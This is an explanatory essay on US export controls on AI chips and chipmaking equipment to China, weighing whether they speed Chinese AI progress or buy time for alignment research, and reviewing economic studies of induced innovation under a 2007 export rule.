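# AI export controls, domestic AI progress and alignment research

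## What the controls restrict and what the question asks

Export controls on AI require a company to obtain a government licence before it sends certain computer chips, or the machines that make such chips, to certain countries or customers. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces them. The controls restrict compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models, which depends on the number and quality of chips a developer can use.

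Critics say that the controls speed up the progress Washington wanted to slow. One version of this argument is that keeping Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, out of China gives its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected home market. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a December 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, calls this the strongest argument that supporters of the controls still have to answer. Critics also say that the controls feed a race between the United States and China in which less attention goes to alignment research, which is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend and on checking that they do. Defenders answer that the controls hold China back and so give the leading laboratories time to do that work. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because the controls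 cover several things and partly because "speed up" can have several meanings.

### From lithography machine to rented chip

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps to improve the model's outputs. Each step consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and training a large model takes so many of these operations that developers spread the work over thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users requires more of this arithmetic.

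In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview from autumn 2026, Nick Brown of the think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft named compute, algorithms and data as the three ingredients of AI, and called compute the most governable. Advanced chips are easier to control than algorithms because they are physical objects made in a few factories, which depend on machines from even fewer suppliers. An algorithm can cross a border in a published paper or in an employee's head.

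The chain begins with lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that makes them and has shipped none to China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Chinese factories rely instead on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and more than 300 ASML systems operate in the country. China kept buying DUV machines under the controls. According to ChinaTalk, it imported roughly 90 immersion lithography machines, the better DUV type, a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two thirds of ASML's exports of them.

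A chip factory uses these machines and many others to make processors. Engineers classify the manufacturing process by "node", a label in nanometres that is now little more than a generation name, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Under the December 2024 definition, American rules count a processor as advanced if it is made at a node of 16/14 nanometres or less, or at any node if its transistors stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat (summarised in Holland & Knight, 2024).

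A useful AI chip needs fast memory as well as a processor. The processor must fetch parameters from memory before it can multiply them, and it sits idle if the memory is slow. Designers therefore mount stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the processor. HBM is a separate product, and a packaging company joins it to the processor at the end. A country that had mastered processors but could not make or buy enough HBM would still be short of AI chips.

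The finished chips go into servers in data centres, where developers can rent computing power without owning any hardware. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware, software or technology behind it.

Nobody has a firm count of how much compute each country can reach. In the ChinaTalk interview, co-host Aqib Zakaria called everyone's numbers hazy but estimated that the United States had more than thirty million "H100 equivalents" as of October 2026. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip used as a common yardstick.) He estimated that China had about one million in Chinese-designed chips and could reach almost another million remotely. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate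 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI compute and smuggled chips about 22%. Both estimates could be right, since Zakaria's first million excludes foreign chips already in China.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced licence requirements for advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* calls this the biggest shift in American policy on technology exports to China in decades.

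Nvidia and other chip designers then engineered products to fall just below the performance limits. On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security released two further rules that covered more of those chips and extended the restrictions to countries in the Middle East and to companies operating outside China but headquartered there. The agency described the target as China's ability both to purchase advanced chips and to manufacture them.

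The December 2024 rules added HBM to the list and extended American law to more goods that foreign factories make with American technology. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its development of its own chip industry.

Two more rules followed in January 2025. One, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), covered foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) and packaging companies. It created a presumption that certain advanced processors are controlled AI chips, and a factory must overcome that presumption before it can ship them freely. The rule was meant to stop Chinese designers from having their own AI chips made abroad.

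The other was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and covered the weights (trained parameters) of certain AI models as well. In May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Nothing replaced the rule for eighteen months, and during that time, according to Reuters, data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent the chips they could not buy.

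Washington then loosened the controls on direct sales as well. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, one generation behind its Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging H200 applications case by case. It had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to licensing records released by a House committee chairman and reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The looser rules have had little effect on the number of chips in China, because none of the approved chips had shipped by that date, Beijing rejected the H200, and Nvidia has since halted the shipments.

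The latest rule, released in mid-November 2026 and effective from 19 November, closes most of the rental route. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre outside the United States that supplies a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

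Total processing performance (TPP) is a measure of a single chip. It is the number of multiplications and additions, counted separately and in trillions, that the chip can perform per second at its peak, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in question, so it takes about 758 H100s to reach the 12,000,000 line. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips cross the same line, or five of the racks that hold 72 of them each.

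That threshold is low, at less than a thousandth of the roughly one million H100 equivalents that Zakaria counted as China's remote access. An operator cannot get under it by spreading a customer's computing over several sites, because the rule adds up data centres that work as one system, even if their only link is digital.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the buyer is, because the agency sees an increased risk that chips sent there will end up in China. It also leaves foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption of January 2025 and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. The repeal ends that rule's controls on model weights, though the government had already introduced other controls on AI models in June 2026.

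American-owned recipients in the five countries need no licence as long as monthly reports are filed. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that the limit on rented compute also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for viewers, if they are non-generative and a filing has been made with the agency. This exemption may be hard to police because, as Mint points out, Alibaba and ByteDance build advanced AI models alongside their shopping and video businesses. National Law Review interprets the rule as not covering compute that a Chinese company rents from an American data centre, since chips inside the United States have never been exported.

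Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The agency maintains that some of these rentals already broke its 2023 rule, which restricted exports "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. But WilmerHale quotes earlier guidance in which the same agency said that the service of providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations at all.

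On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Congress may soon tighten the controls further. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, by Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg, reports both the blacklisting and an agreement by congressional leaders in early December to attach three bills to the annual defence act. According to the article, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, though a version that Lau and colleagues describe would have made the ban permanent. The Chip Security Act would require a means of tracking exported chips, and the Match Act would push the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their limits on chipmaking machines. None of the three was law as of 4 December. The Dutch government has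 rejected the Match Act, and China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures against the November rule but has not yet taken any, as The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports.

### Faster than what?

A control speeds up progress if a given level of capability arrives earlier with the control than it would have without it. Nobody can observe when it would have arrived without the control. Chinese chipmakers have grown since 2022, but they were also growing before then, with state funding, so their growth alone doesn't show whether they grew faster than they would have without the controls.

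The answer also depends on what is measured, because domestic chip production can grow while the compute available for training models shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without controls Chinese developers would have used 1,000 units of compute this year, 100 from domestic chips and 900 from imports. With controls, they use 300 units from domestic chips and 300 from abroad. Domestic chip production is then three times what it would have been, but total compute is 40% lower. Critics and defenders of the controls can each cite an accurate figure and draw opposite conclusions. The fall in compute also doesn't determine how good the models will be, since developers who are short of chips may put more effort into better algorithms.

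The answer also depends on the time horizon. The 300 domestic units may be the start of an industry that in ten years supplies more than free trade would have, or they may be the most that Chinese factories can make with older machines. Extending an answer from next year to ten years from now requires an argument about how chip industries improve with experience.

The counterfactual also has to specify which controls are missing. Chip controls create demand for Chinese chips by removing foreign competition, while equipment controls make those chips harder to produce. The two could well have opposite effects on localisation, the replacement of imported chips, tools and parts with domestic ones. ChinaTalk takes roughly this view. According to its summary of the interview, China could approach or even reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade if it keeps importing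 machines at the present rate. The remedy discussed there is tighter limits on machines, not freer trade in chips.

The Institute for Progress estimates that about 46% of China's AI compute in 2026 came through rental, which the rules did not cover, and smuggling, which violated them. If that is even roughly right, the experience of 2022 to 2026 is evidence about leaky controls and only limited evidence about what strict ones would do. The rule of November 2026 has been in force for too short a time to provide that evidence.

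Finally, the same export control could in principle slow AI progress in China and speed it up in the United States, because chips that do not go to Chinese customers may go to American ones. Mint expects this to happen at data centres in Malaysia that Chinese companies may now have to leave. Operators there are already looking for American tenants.

### Three ways to count alignment research

"More alignment research" is just as ambiguous. It could mean more research in total over a given period, measured for example in researcher-years, or a larger share of all AI research. It could also mean more research done before AI becomes dangerously capable, meaning that a system that does not do what its developers intend could cause irreversible harm. This last meaning is closest to what worries people, because research done after the harm cannot prevent it.

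The three can move in opposite directions. The numbers below, again invented, compare a world without controls with two in which controls have different side effects.

| | AI researchers | Working on alignment | Share | Years until the dangerous level | Alignment researcher-years before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 10 | 500 |
| Controls that set off a race | 2,000 | 80 | 4% | 5 | 400 |
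| Controls that slow progress | 900 | 36 | 4% | 15 | 540 |

Less alignment work gets done in time in the race than in the slow world. The dangerous level arrives five years sooner, with 100 fewer researcher-years of alignment work completed by then. This happens even though the field employs 60% more people in the race and shrinks by more than a quarter in the slow world, so counting jobs or papers would be misleading. Alignment's share wouldn't reveal the difference either, because it falls to 4% in the slow world and is also 4% in the race.

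This makes evidence hard to get. One can at least try to measure the total and the share, but nobody knows when the dangerous level will arrive, which is when the count stops. The share could stand in for that count if capability came from researchers' labour alone. The dangerous level would then arrive after a fixed quantity of other AI research, and the alignment work done by that point would depend only on the ratio between the two. But capability also depends on compute, so a policy that changes the supply of chips, as chip controls do, can move the date without changing what researchers work on.

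Researcher-years are a crude unit, because researchers may learn more from a year of work on models close to the dangerous level than from a year on much weaker ones. If so, an early delay is worth less than a later one of the same length.

The effect on alignment research also depends on whose progress the controls change. The time available for that research ends when the first developer anywhere reaches the dangerous level, and for now that developer would probably be American. Mint reports that researchers in both countries put American models roughly six months ahead of Chinese ones. A control that slowed only Chinese developers would widen that lead without giving alignment researchers more time. It would add alignment research before the dangerous level only if the American laboratories used the wider lead, for example by slowing down or moving people and chips to safety work. If they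 instead sped up with the chips that China did not get, they would reach the dangerous level sooner.

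## Three answers and the reasoning behind them

People who worry about advanced AI were arguing about the controls within a week of the first rules. On 14 October 2022, Stephen Clare posted *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name poppinfresh (2022). He asked how the rules would affect existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He was unsure whether the rules would slow Chinese AI for years or decades, whether they made war more or less likely, and whether they would spoil cooperation on other dangers such as pandemics.

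Three main answers have emerged since then: that the controls backfire, that they provide more time, and that their effect depends on when powerful AI arrives. Hardly anyone argues for every step from chips to alignment research. Most people defend only one or two, so the full arguments have to be pieced together from several people's work.

### The controls backfire

1. Chip controls shut foreign competitors out of China. Chinese chipmakers collect the revenue that those competitors would have earned and spend it on developing better chips.
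2. AI developers who are short of chips find ways to train good models with less compute.
3. Once China can make enough advanced chips, it will have both the chips and the efficient methods, and its AI will advance faster than it would have under free trade.
4. Controls aimed openly at Chinese AI convince both countries that they are in a race and make an agreement to slow down harder to reach.
5. Developers in a race put off safety work so that they can release models sooner.

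Therefore the controls reduce the amount of alignment research that gets done before AI becomes dangerous.

Companies and think tanks have mostly defended the claims about chips and efficiency. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, has even publicly thanked the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*, he said Huawei would not have developed its new LogicFolding chip architecture without American pressure, which had also allowed China's chip supply chain to grow.

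In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) explains how this could happen. Chinese AI companies used to rely on Nvidia's chips and wrote their software for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA. But a company can't plan a billion-dollar business around a supplier that the next American rule may cut off. Many firms therefore turned to Chinese chips, and their orders now help finance Nvidia's competitors. If Castro is right, a control can do lasting damage even if Washington later lifts it, because customers know it could come back.

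Castro accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse technology. Tom's Hardware estimates the delay to Chinese AI at a few years. Pak (2026) interviewed Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, for *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*. Li expects the November 2026 rule to slow Chinese AI firms but says the controls leave Chinese chipmakers with the whole home market.

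The argument about efficiency became popular in January 2025, when the Chinese startup DeepSeek released strong models that it said it had trained with a fraction of the usual compute. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that American developers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well, while DeepSeek's engineers had to. The commentary makes its conclusion conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims and mentions unproven suggestions that the company had more compute than it disclosed. It also says that China will "inevitably" learn to make leading chips and will then combine them with its efficient methods. Even if it does, the timing matters, because if China takes twenty years to make those chips, the controls could hold back its AI for most of that time.

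The claims about racing come mainly from people worried about existential risk. In a comment under poppinfresh's post, Geoffrey Miller wrote that the rules would tell Beijing that Washington saw AI as central to future military power and believed it was in an arms race. He thought this a great way to make China invest even more talent and money in AI. In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Sun (2026) makes a related argument that doesn't rely on signaling: dependence on scarce resources drives China to acquire AI capability, so tighter controls strengthen that drive. Another forum writer, alesziegler, thinks the controls make Chinese leaders more paranoid and so less willing to agree to a joint pause in AI development.

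In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, published an essay proposing that the industry slow down and asking Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) provides some evidence of this hostility, reporting that the Chinese government reacted badly to the essay. But Chinese readers had responded differently to an essay on AI risk that Amodei published in January. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes a faithful summary on an influential WeChat account, which called him "gentle and elegant" although he is one of the best-known supporters of chip controls. So the dispute over chips may damage talks between governments without stopping safety ideas from reaching Chinese engineers.

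Several holders of this view have money at stake. Huawei sells the chips that replace Nvidia's, so it gains from the controls on foreign chips, but it loses from the controls on chipmaking machines. Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied President Trump for looser rules. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says its authors reach their findings independently. The forum writers declare no such interest, and alesziegler denies being Chinese, American or a paid agent of either country.

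Xu's thanks are weak evidence even apart from his interest, because he too can only guess what Huawei would have done without the controls.

### The controls buy time

1. Chinese AI developers lack chips more than anything else, and better algorithms cannot make up for the shortage.
2. Well-enforced controls therefore widen the American lead.
3. With a wide lead, American developers can afford to do safety work before they release a model, and their government can regulate them without fear of falling behind.
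4. A wide lead also lets the United States negotiate with China about AI safety from a position of strength.
5. American developers take more precautions than Chinese ones, so the world is safer if the Americans reach dangerous capabilities first.

Therefore the controls increase the amount of alignment research that gets done before AI becomes dangerous.

The fullest statement of this view is Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026. It answers the argument about efficiency by pointing out that developers find better algorithms through experiments, which take compute. An efficient method also helps a developer more if it has more chips. If two developers both learn to get twice as much out of each chip, the one with ten times as many chips gains ten times as much. This is why Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, could conclude that the controls were even more important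 than before, while Brookings drew the opposite conclusion about the same models in the same month.

Anthropic notes that Beijing was spending heavily on Chinese chipmakers years before the controls, and that Huawei is still on course to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The 4% figure comes from CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which makes generous assumptions about Huawei's output.

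Chinese models are only months behind, which seems to contradict the claim that chips matter so much. Anthropic blames smuggling, chips rented abroad and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). According to its paper, Chinese laboratories distill American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic estimates that closing these routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The November 2026 rule has since closed most of the rental route, as the paper advised.

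The paper then sets out two scenarios for 2028, the year by which Anthropic expects AI to be powerful enough to transform economies and militaries.

In the first scenario, Washington has tightened the controls, enforced them and curbed distillation. Chinese chipmakers remain years behind because they can't get advanced machines or have them serviced. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American lab makes a big advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for the technology. Most of the world uses American AI, more countries join the American side, and Washington gains leverage to make Beijing cooperate on AI governance.

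In the second, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the rules. Chinese factories still make too few chips, but Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months because of distillation and foreign compute. Beijing makes up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster in its economy and armed forces, and its hackers get further into American infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres across poorer countries. They can spare older Chinese chips for these because bought, smuggled or rented American chips help meet demand at home.

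These scenarios mostly concern the balance of power between states. Neither includes an estimate of how much alignment research anyone does. The American laboratories in the good scenario don't slow down, so their wider lead adds no time before AI becomes dangerous. The paper has no scenario in which tight controls fail or American developers use their lead to go faster.

Amodei (2026) has since supplied the missing step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asks developers to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wants the chip and equipment controls so that China does not overtake the United States in the meantime. In this version, the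 controls only let developers slow down without losing the US lead, and the extra research comes from the slowdown.

Anthropic's evidence that American developers are more careful is mixed. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. But this test measures protection against misuse, which is only loosely related to how much a developer invests in alignment research. In 2022, the commenter ofer asked for evidence that the Chinese government cared less than the American government about existential risk from AI, and pointed to principles that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2019. Those principles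 call for research on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and for avoiding a "malicious AI race".

*Export Controls Are AI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It argues that existential risk grows with the number of actors who hold powerful AI, and that controls keep that number down. It compares AI to nuclear weapons and ranks three policies for them. The best is to stop their spread while cooperating on reactor safety and waste, the second best is only to stop their spread, and the worst is to rely on diplomacy alone. The essay argues that containment and cooperation can coexist because different people work on them. Governments and research institutes such as RAND work on controls, while organisations such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and Concordia talk to Chinese counterparts.

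The essay acknowledges more downsides to controls than Anthropic does. It accepts that controls create winners and losers, that Chinese researchers have no reason to agree that Americans should control access, and that blocking today's Chinese models hampers cooperation without an obvious safety benefit. It therefore suggests banning chip sales but letting Chinese companies rent plenty of compute, with monitoring for dangerous uses. Anthropic wants to stop them from renting it. The two disagree because renting lets Chinese developers catch up but leaves others in control of the chips and able to switch them off.

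Anthropic competes with the developers it wants to restrict. It also has few Chinese sales left to lose, because it already bars majority Chinese-owned companies worldwide from using its models, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on its behalf. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* comes from someone who works on export controls professionally. None of this makes their arguments wrong, but Anthropic's choice of evidence about Chinese laboratories deserves the same suspicion as Huawei's account of its own success.

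### It depends on when powerful AI arrives

1. Chip controls can reduce the compute available in China within a year or two, whereas a domestic industry that can replace the imports takes much longer to build.
2. If superintelligence arrives before that industry matures, the delay is most of what the controls achieve, and the country that gets there first may keep its advantage.
3. If superintelligence is decades away, China will have its own chips by then. The United States will have given up sales and influence for a lead that did not last.
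4. Until then, countries will gain more from using AI well than from having the best chips.
5. Nobody yet knows how soon superintelligence will arrive.

Therefore the controls can buy useful time for alignment research if powerful AI is near, and probably cannot if it is far off.

In Foreign Affairs in January 2026, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked whether AI progress would accelerate toward superintelligence or level off for a long time, as Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) recounts. They argued that if superintelligence is achievable, rivals could not copy it quickly, so the United States should tighten every layer of the controls as far as it can enforce them. Sullivan was national security adviser when the controls began, so he is defending a policy he helped to make.

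Brookings accepts that a short delay could be decisive if superintelligence were near, but denies that it is near. In February 2026 it claimed that adding more data and compute had stopped producing breakthroughs, that the leading models had become hard to tell apart, and that future gains would come from useful applications. Meanwhile, the Chinese developer Zhipu had built GLM-5, a model with similar coding ability, entirely on domestic chips. If a short delay is no longer decisive, the controls mainly give Chinese suppliers the world's largest chip market, and selling Nvidia's H200 in China makes sense.

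Later evidence counts against the claim of a plateau. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April, helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. By September, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Both reports come from a company with a stake in the debate, and faster progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is close. But Brookings based its case for looser controls on evidence of a slowdown, so a reader who accepts its reasoning should now look more favourably on strict controls.

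One can also argue from timing that chip policy hardly matters. A chip factory takes years to plan, build and equip. If AI takes off in the next two or three years, the factories that will supply it already exist or are under construction, and a policy about where to build new ones comes too late. If AI instead raises economic growth gradually, the benefits go to whoever uses it. A Chinese manufacturer that automates its factories with rented American models gains more than an American firm whose regulators forbid it to do the same. Smugglers and middlemen also keep moving chips to wherever buyers pay most, so a ban raises the price of chips much as a tax would.

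This argument fails for timelines between the two extremes. Powerful AI could easily arrive in five or ten years, which is late enough for today's controls to change how much compute each country has and too early for China to have replaced everything it used to import. Another mistake is to treat a policy on where to build factories as if it were a policy on where to send finished chips. A factory takes years to affect the chip supply, but blocking a shipment leaves a data centre with fewer chips within months. Equipment controls fall in between, since they limit what Chinese factories can make several years from now.

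Advanced chips are also not much like oil or steel. Very few companies can make them, and a developer who rents them abroad depends on a supplier whose government may cut off access. A ban that stops only some of the trade can therefore still leave one country with far more compute than another. Given these objections, the timing argument is a poor case against export controls, at least over the next decade, though it is still a reason not to expect much from new factories.

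Even people who agree about timing can disagree about the controls. In a comment on poppinfresh's post, aogara guessed that the rules would slow Chinese AI by a few years, but that the United States would lose its influence because it could no longer use the supply of chips to press China for safety standards. He thought that people who expect powerful AI later should care more about this influence. He also preferred that American developers build powerful AI first, because OpenAI and DeepMind took existential risk seriously and he knew of no major group in China that did.

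For alesziegler, short timelines are a reason to loosen the controls. If superintelligence is coming soon, the right response is an international pause, and the two countries will need to trust each other to agree on one. A head start for the United States helps only if American superintelligence is likely to turn out well, and alesziegler sees no reason to believe that.

alesziegler would loosen the controls under long timelines too, for a reason unrelated to AI. Governments normally reserve severe trade restrictions for pariah states such as Russia, and the wish to avoid them helps to deter countries from starting wars. If China faces such restrictions anyway, it has less to lose by attacking a neighbour. alesziegler admits to being unsure of this argument, and it depends on Chinese leaders regarding chip controls as comparable to the sanctions on Russia, which cover far more of the economy.

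Knowing when powerful AI will arrive therefore settles less than Sullivan and Brookings suppose. Even if it is near, one still has to decide whether an American lead or a joint pause would do more for safety.

### Questions that evidence could answer

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much worse it would be for the Chinese Communist Party to control the most capable AI. Much of the rest is about facts.

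- Have Chinese chipmakers grown faster since 2022 than state funding alone would have made them grow? Their market share is a poor guide, because it rises automatically when foreign suppliers leave. CSIS' *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic firms will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. It would be more telling if the firms that the controls shield most from imports had raised their research spending and output more than other Chinese chipmakers.
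- Do developers who are short of chips find better training methods, or only different ones? If scarcity helps, Chinese laboratories with the least compute should account for more than their share of the methods that everyone later adopts. If compute matters more, the laboratories with access to foreign chips should lead in methods as well.
- How far could Chinese developers get without an American leader to follow? ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice as far as now, if it could not learn from American models and methods. If that is right, an American slowdown would also slow China, and developers could afford more time for safety than the present gap suggests.
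- What do American developers do when their lead grows? If the companies let outsiders see them, records of release dates, staffing and compute use could show whether safety work benefits.
- Do the controls reduce cooperation on safety? One could check whether official talks, joint research and the adoption of safety practices in China changed each time Washington tightened or loosened the rules. Other quarrels between the two countries would make the answer uncertain.
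- Will China be able to replace imported chips before AI becomes dangerous? The output of Chinese factories, especially of high-bandwidth memory, bears on one date, and the pace at which AI takes over AI research bears on the other. An error of a few years in either could change which view is right.

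## Whether firms innovate more when imports are cut off

People who argue that controls backfire assume that companies respond to a lost import by inventing a replacement. Economists call it induced innovation when an input becomes scarce or expensive and firms direct more research toward replacing it or using less of it. But a shortage also makes research harder. Engineers learn from foreign machines and run experiments on them, and a company that can't get them may earn less to spend on research.

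An import control raises the value of a domestic substitute but can lower the chance of inventing it, and a firm's expected gain from research is the product of the two. Suppose, for illustration, that a substitute is worth 2 million yuan to a firm that can also import the original, and that a research project has a 50% chance of success. The expected gain is 1 million yuan. Once a control blocks the import, the substitute is worth 6 million. If the chance of success falls to 30%, the expected gain rises to 1.8 million, and the firm has more reason to do research. If the chance falls to 10%, because the firm has also lost the tools it needs, the expected gain falls to 600,000. Theory alone therefore can't show whether a control leads to more or less research.

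*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) adds that research may not change if firms stockpile the controlled goods, buy them through other companies or receive subsidies that offset lost profits. Hayakawa and Yang expect firms near the technological frontier to respond better, because these firms know enough to close the gap themselves.

Earlier research on Chinese trade is divided on whether access to foreign technology reduces domestic innovation. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, cite work arguing that easier access to foreign technology reduced Chinese innovation after the country joined the World Trade Organization. If imports displaced domestic research then, blocking them might revive it. But Hayakawa and Yang cite other studies in which imported technology and Chinese firms' own research reinforced each other.

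### The 2007 rule

The most direct test comes from an American rule that was older and milder than the AI export controls. From June 2007, exporters needed a licence to sell certain goods to China if they knew, or should have known, that the goods would be used for military purposes there. Many exporters couldn't tell which Chinese customers had military ties and stopped selling to avoid the legal risk.

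The 2006 draft of this "China Military Catch-All Rule" covered 77 product categories. After public comments, officials reviewed each product's military use, the volume of American exports and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They kept 59 categories, including jet engines, computer-controlled lathes, ball bearings and headphones. The 18 categories they dropped provide a comparison group, which includes some textile machinery, multimeters and optical instruments for inspecting semiconductor wafers.

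Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 categories before 2007 with manufacturers that had imported some of the 18 and none of the 59. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's:

effect = (importers of controlled goods after 2007 − before) − (comparison firms after 2007 − before)

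The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the general growth of Chinese research. This helps because nobody can observe what would have happened without the control. The regression also adjusts for permanent differences between firms, for events in each county in each year, and for how fast each firm was growing and patenting before the rule. The data cover about 10,000 firms between 2000 and 2013.

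| Outcome | Estimated effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| Controlled imports from the United States | −89.5% |
| Controlled imports from the whole world | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications on controlled technologies | +65.1% |
| Patent applications on other technologies | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on applications | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
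| Capital | −5.7% |
| Domestic suppliers' patent applications on controlled technologies | +361% |

Other countries' exports did not make up for the lost American goods. The affected firms increased their research within two years and kept it higher through 2013, when the data end. They also patented more in fields unrelated to the controlled goods, which the economists interpret as a broad adjustment to the loss. Most firms still filed no patent applications in a given year. The share that filed any rose by 2.8 percentage points from an average of 12%.

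More patent applications could mean more copying of foreign designs. To check this, Liu and colleagues counted the applications that the Chinese patent office later granted, since it should reject copies of known technology, and found that grants also rose. They did not measure how often later inventors cited the patents, which would have been a better measure of quality.

The firms' sales and capital fell slightly, and their profits and employment showed no clear change. The economists did not estimate the effect on productivity, and they leave open whether the extra research led to lasting technological progress. *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) goes further and presents the study as a warning that export controls may backfire. The study supports that warning if a control is meant to prevent research, but the fall in imports matters more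 if the aim is to keep useful machines out of Chinese factories.

### How reliable the estimates are

The direction of the 2007 result is more certain than its size. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar one, patenting still rose clearly, but the increase in R&D spending was too small to distinguish from chance. A third method, synthetic difference-in-differences, showed a clear rise in R&D spending but not in total patent applications. Only the increase in patents on controlled technologies was clear in every version.

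The percentages also depend on how the economists handled zeros. Most firms reported no R&D and no patents in a typical year, and zero has no logarithm, so they used the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(y + √(y² + 1)), which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is zero at zero. On this scale, a firm that starts to report R&D counts for much more than a firm that enlarges an existing budget. The share of firms with any R&D rose by 3.6 percentage points from an average of 32%. If the firms that started reporting R&D spent about as much as the rest, they account for roughly 70% of the measured effect. So the 49.1% mostly reflects firms that began to report R&D, and the growth in total R&D spending may have been quite different.

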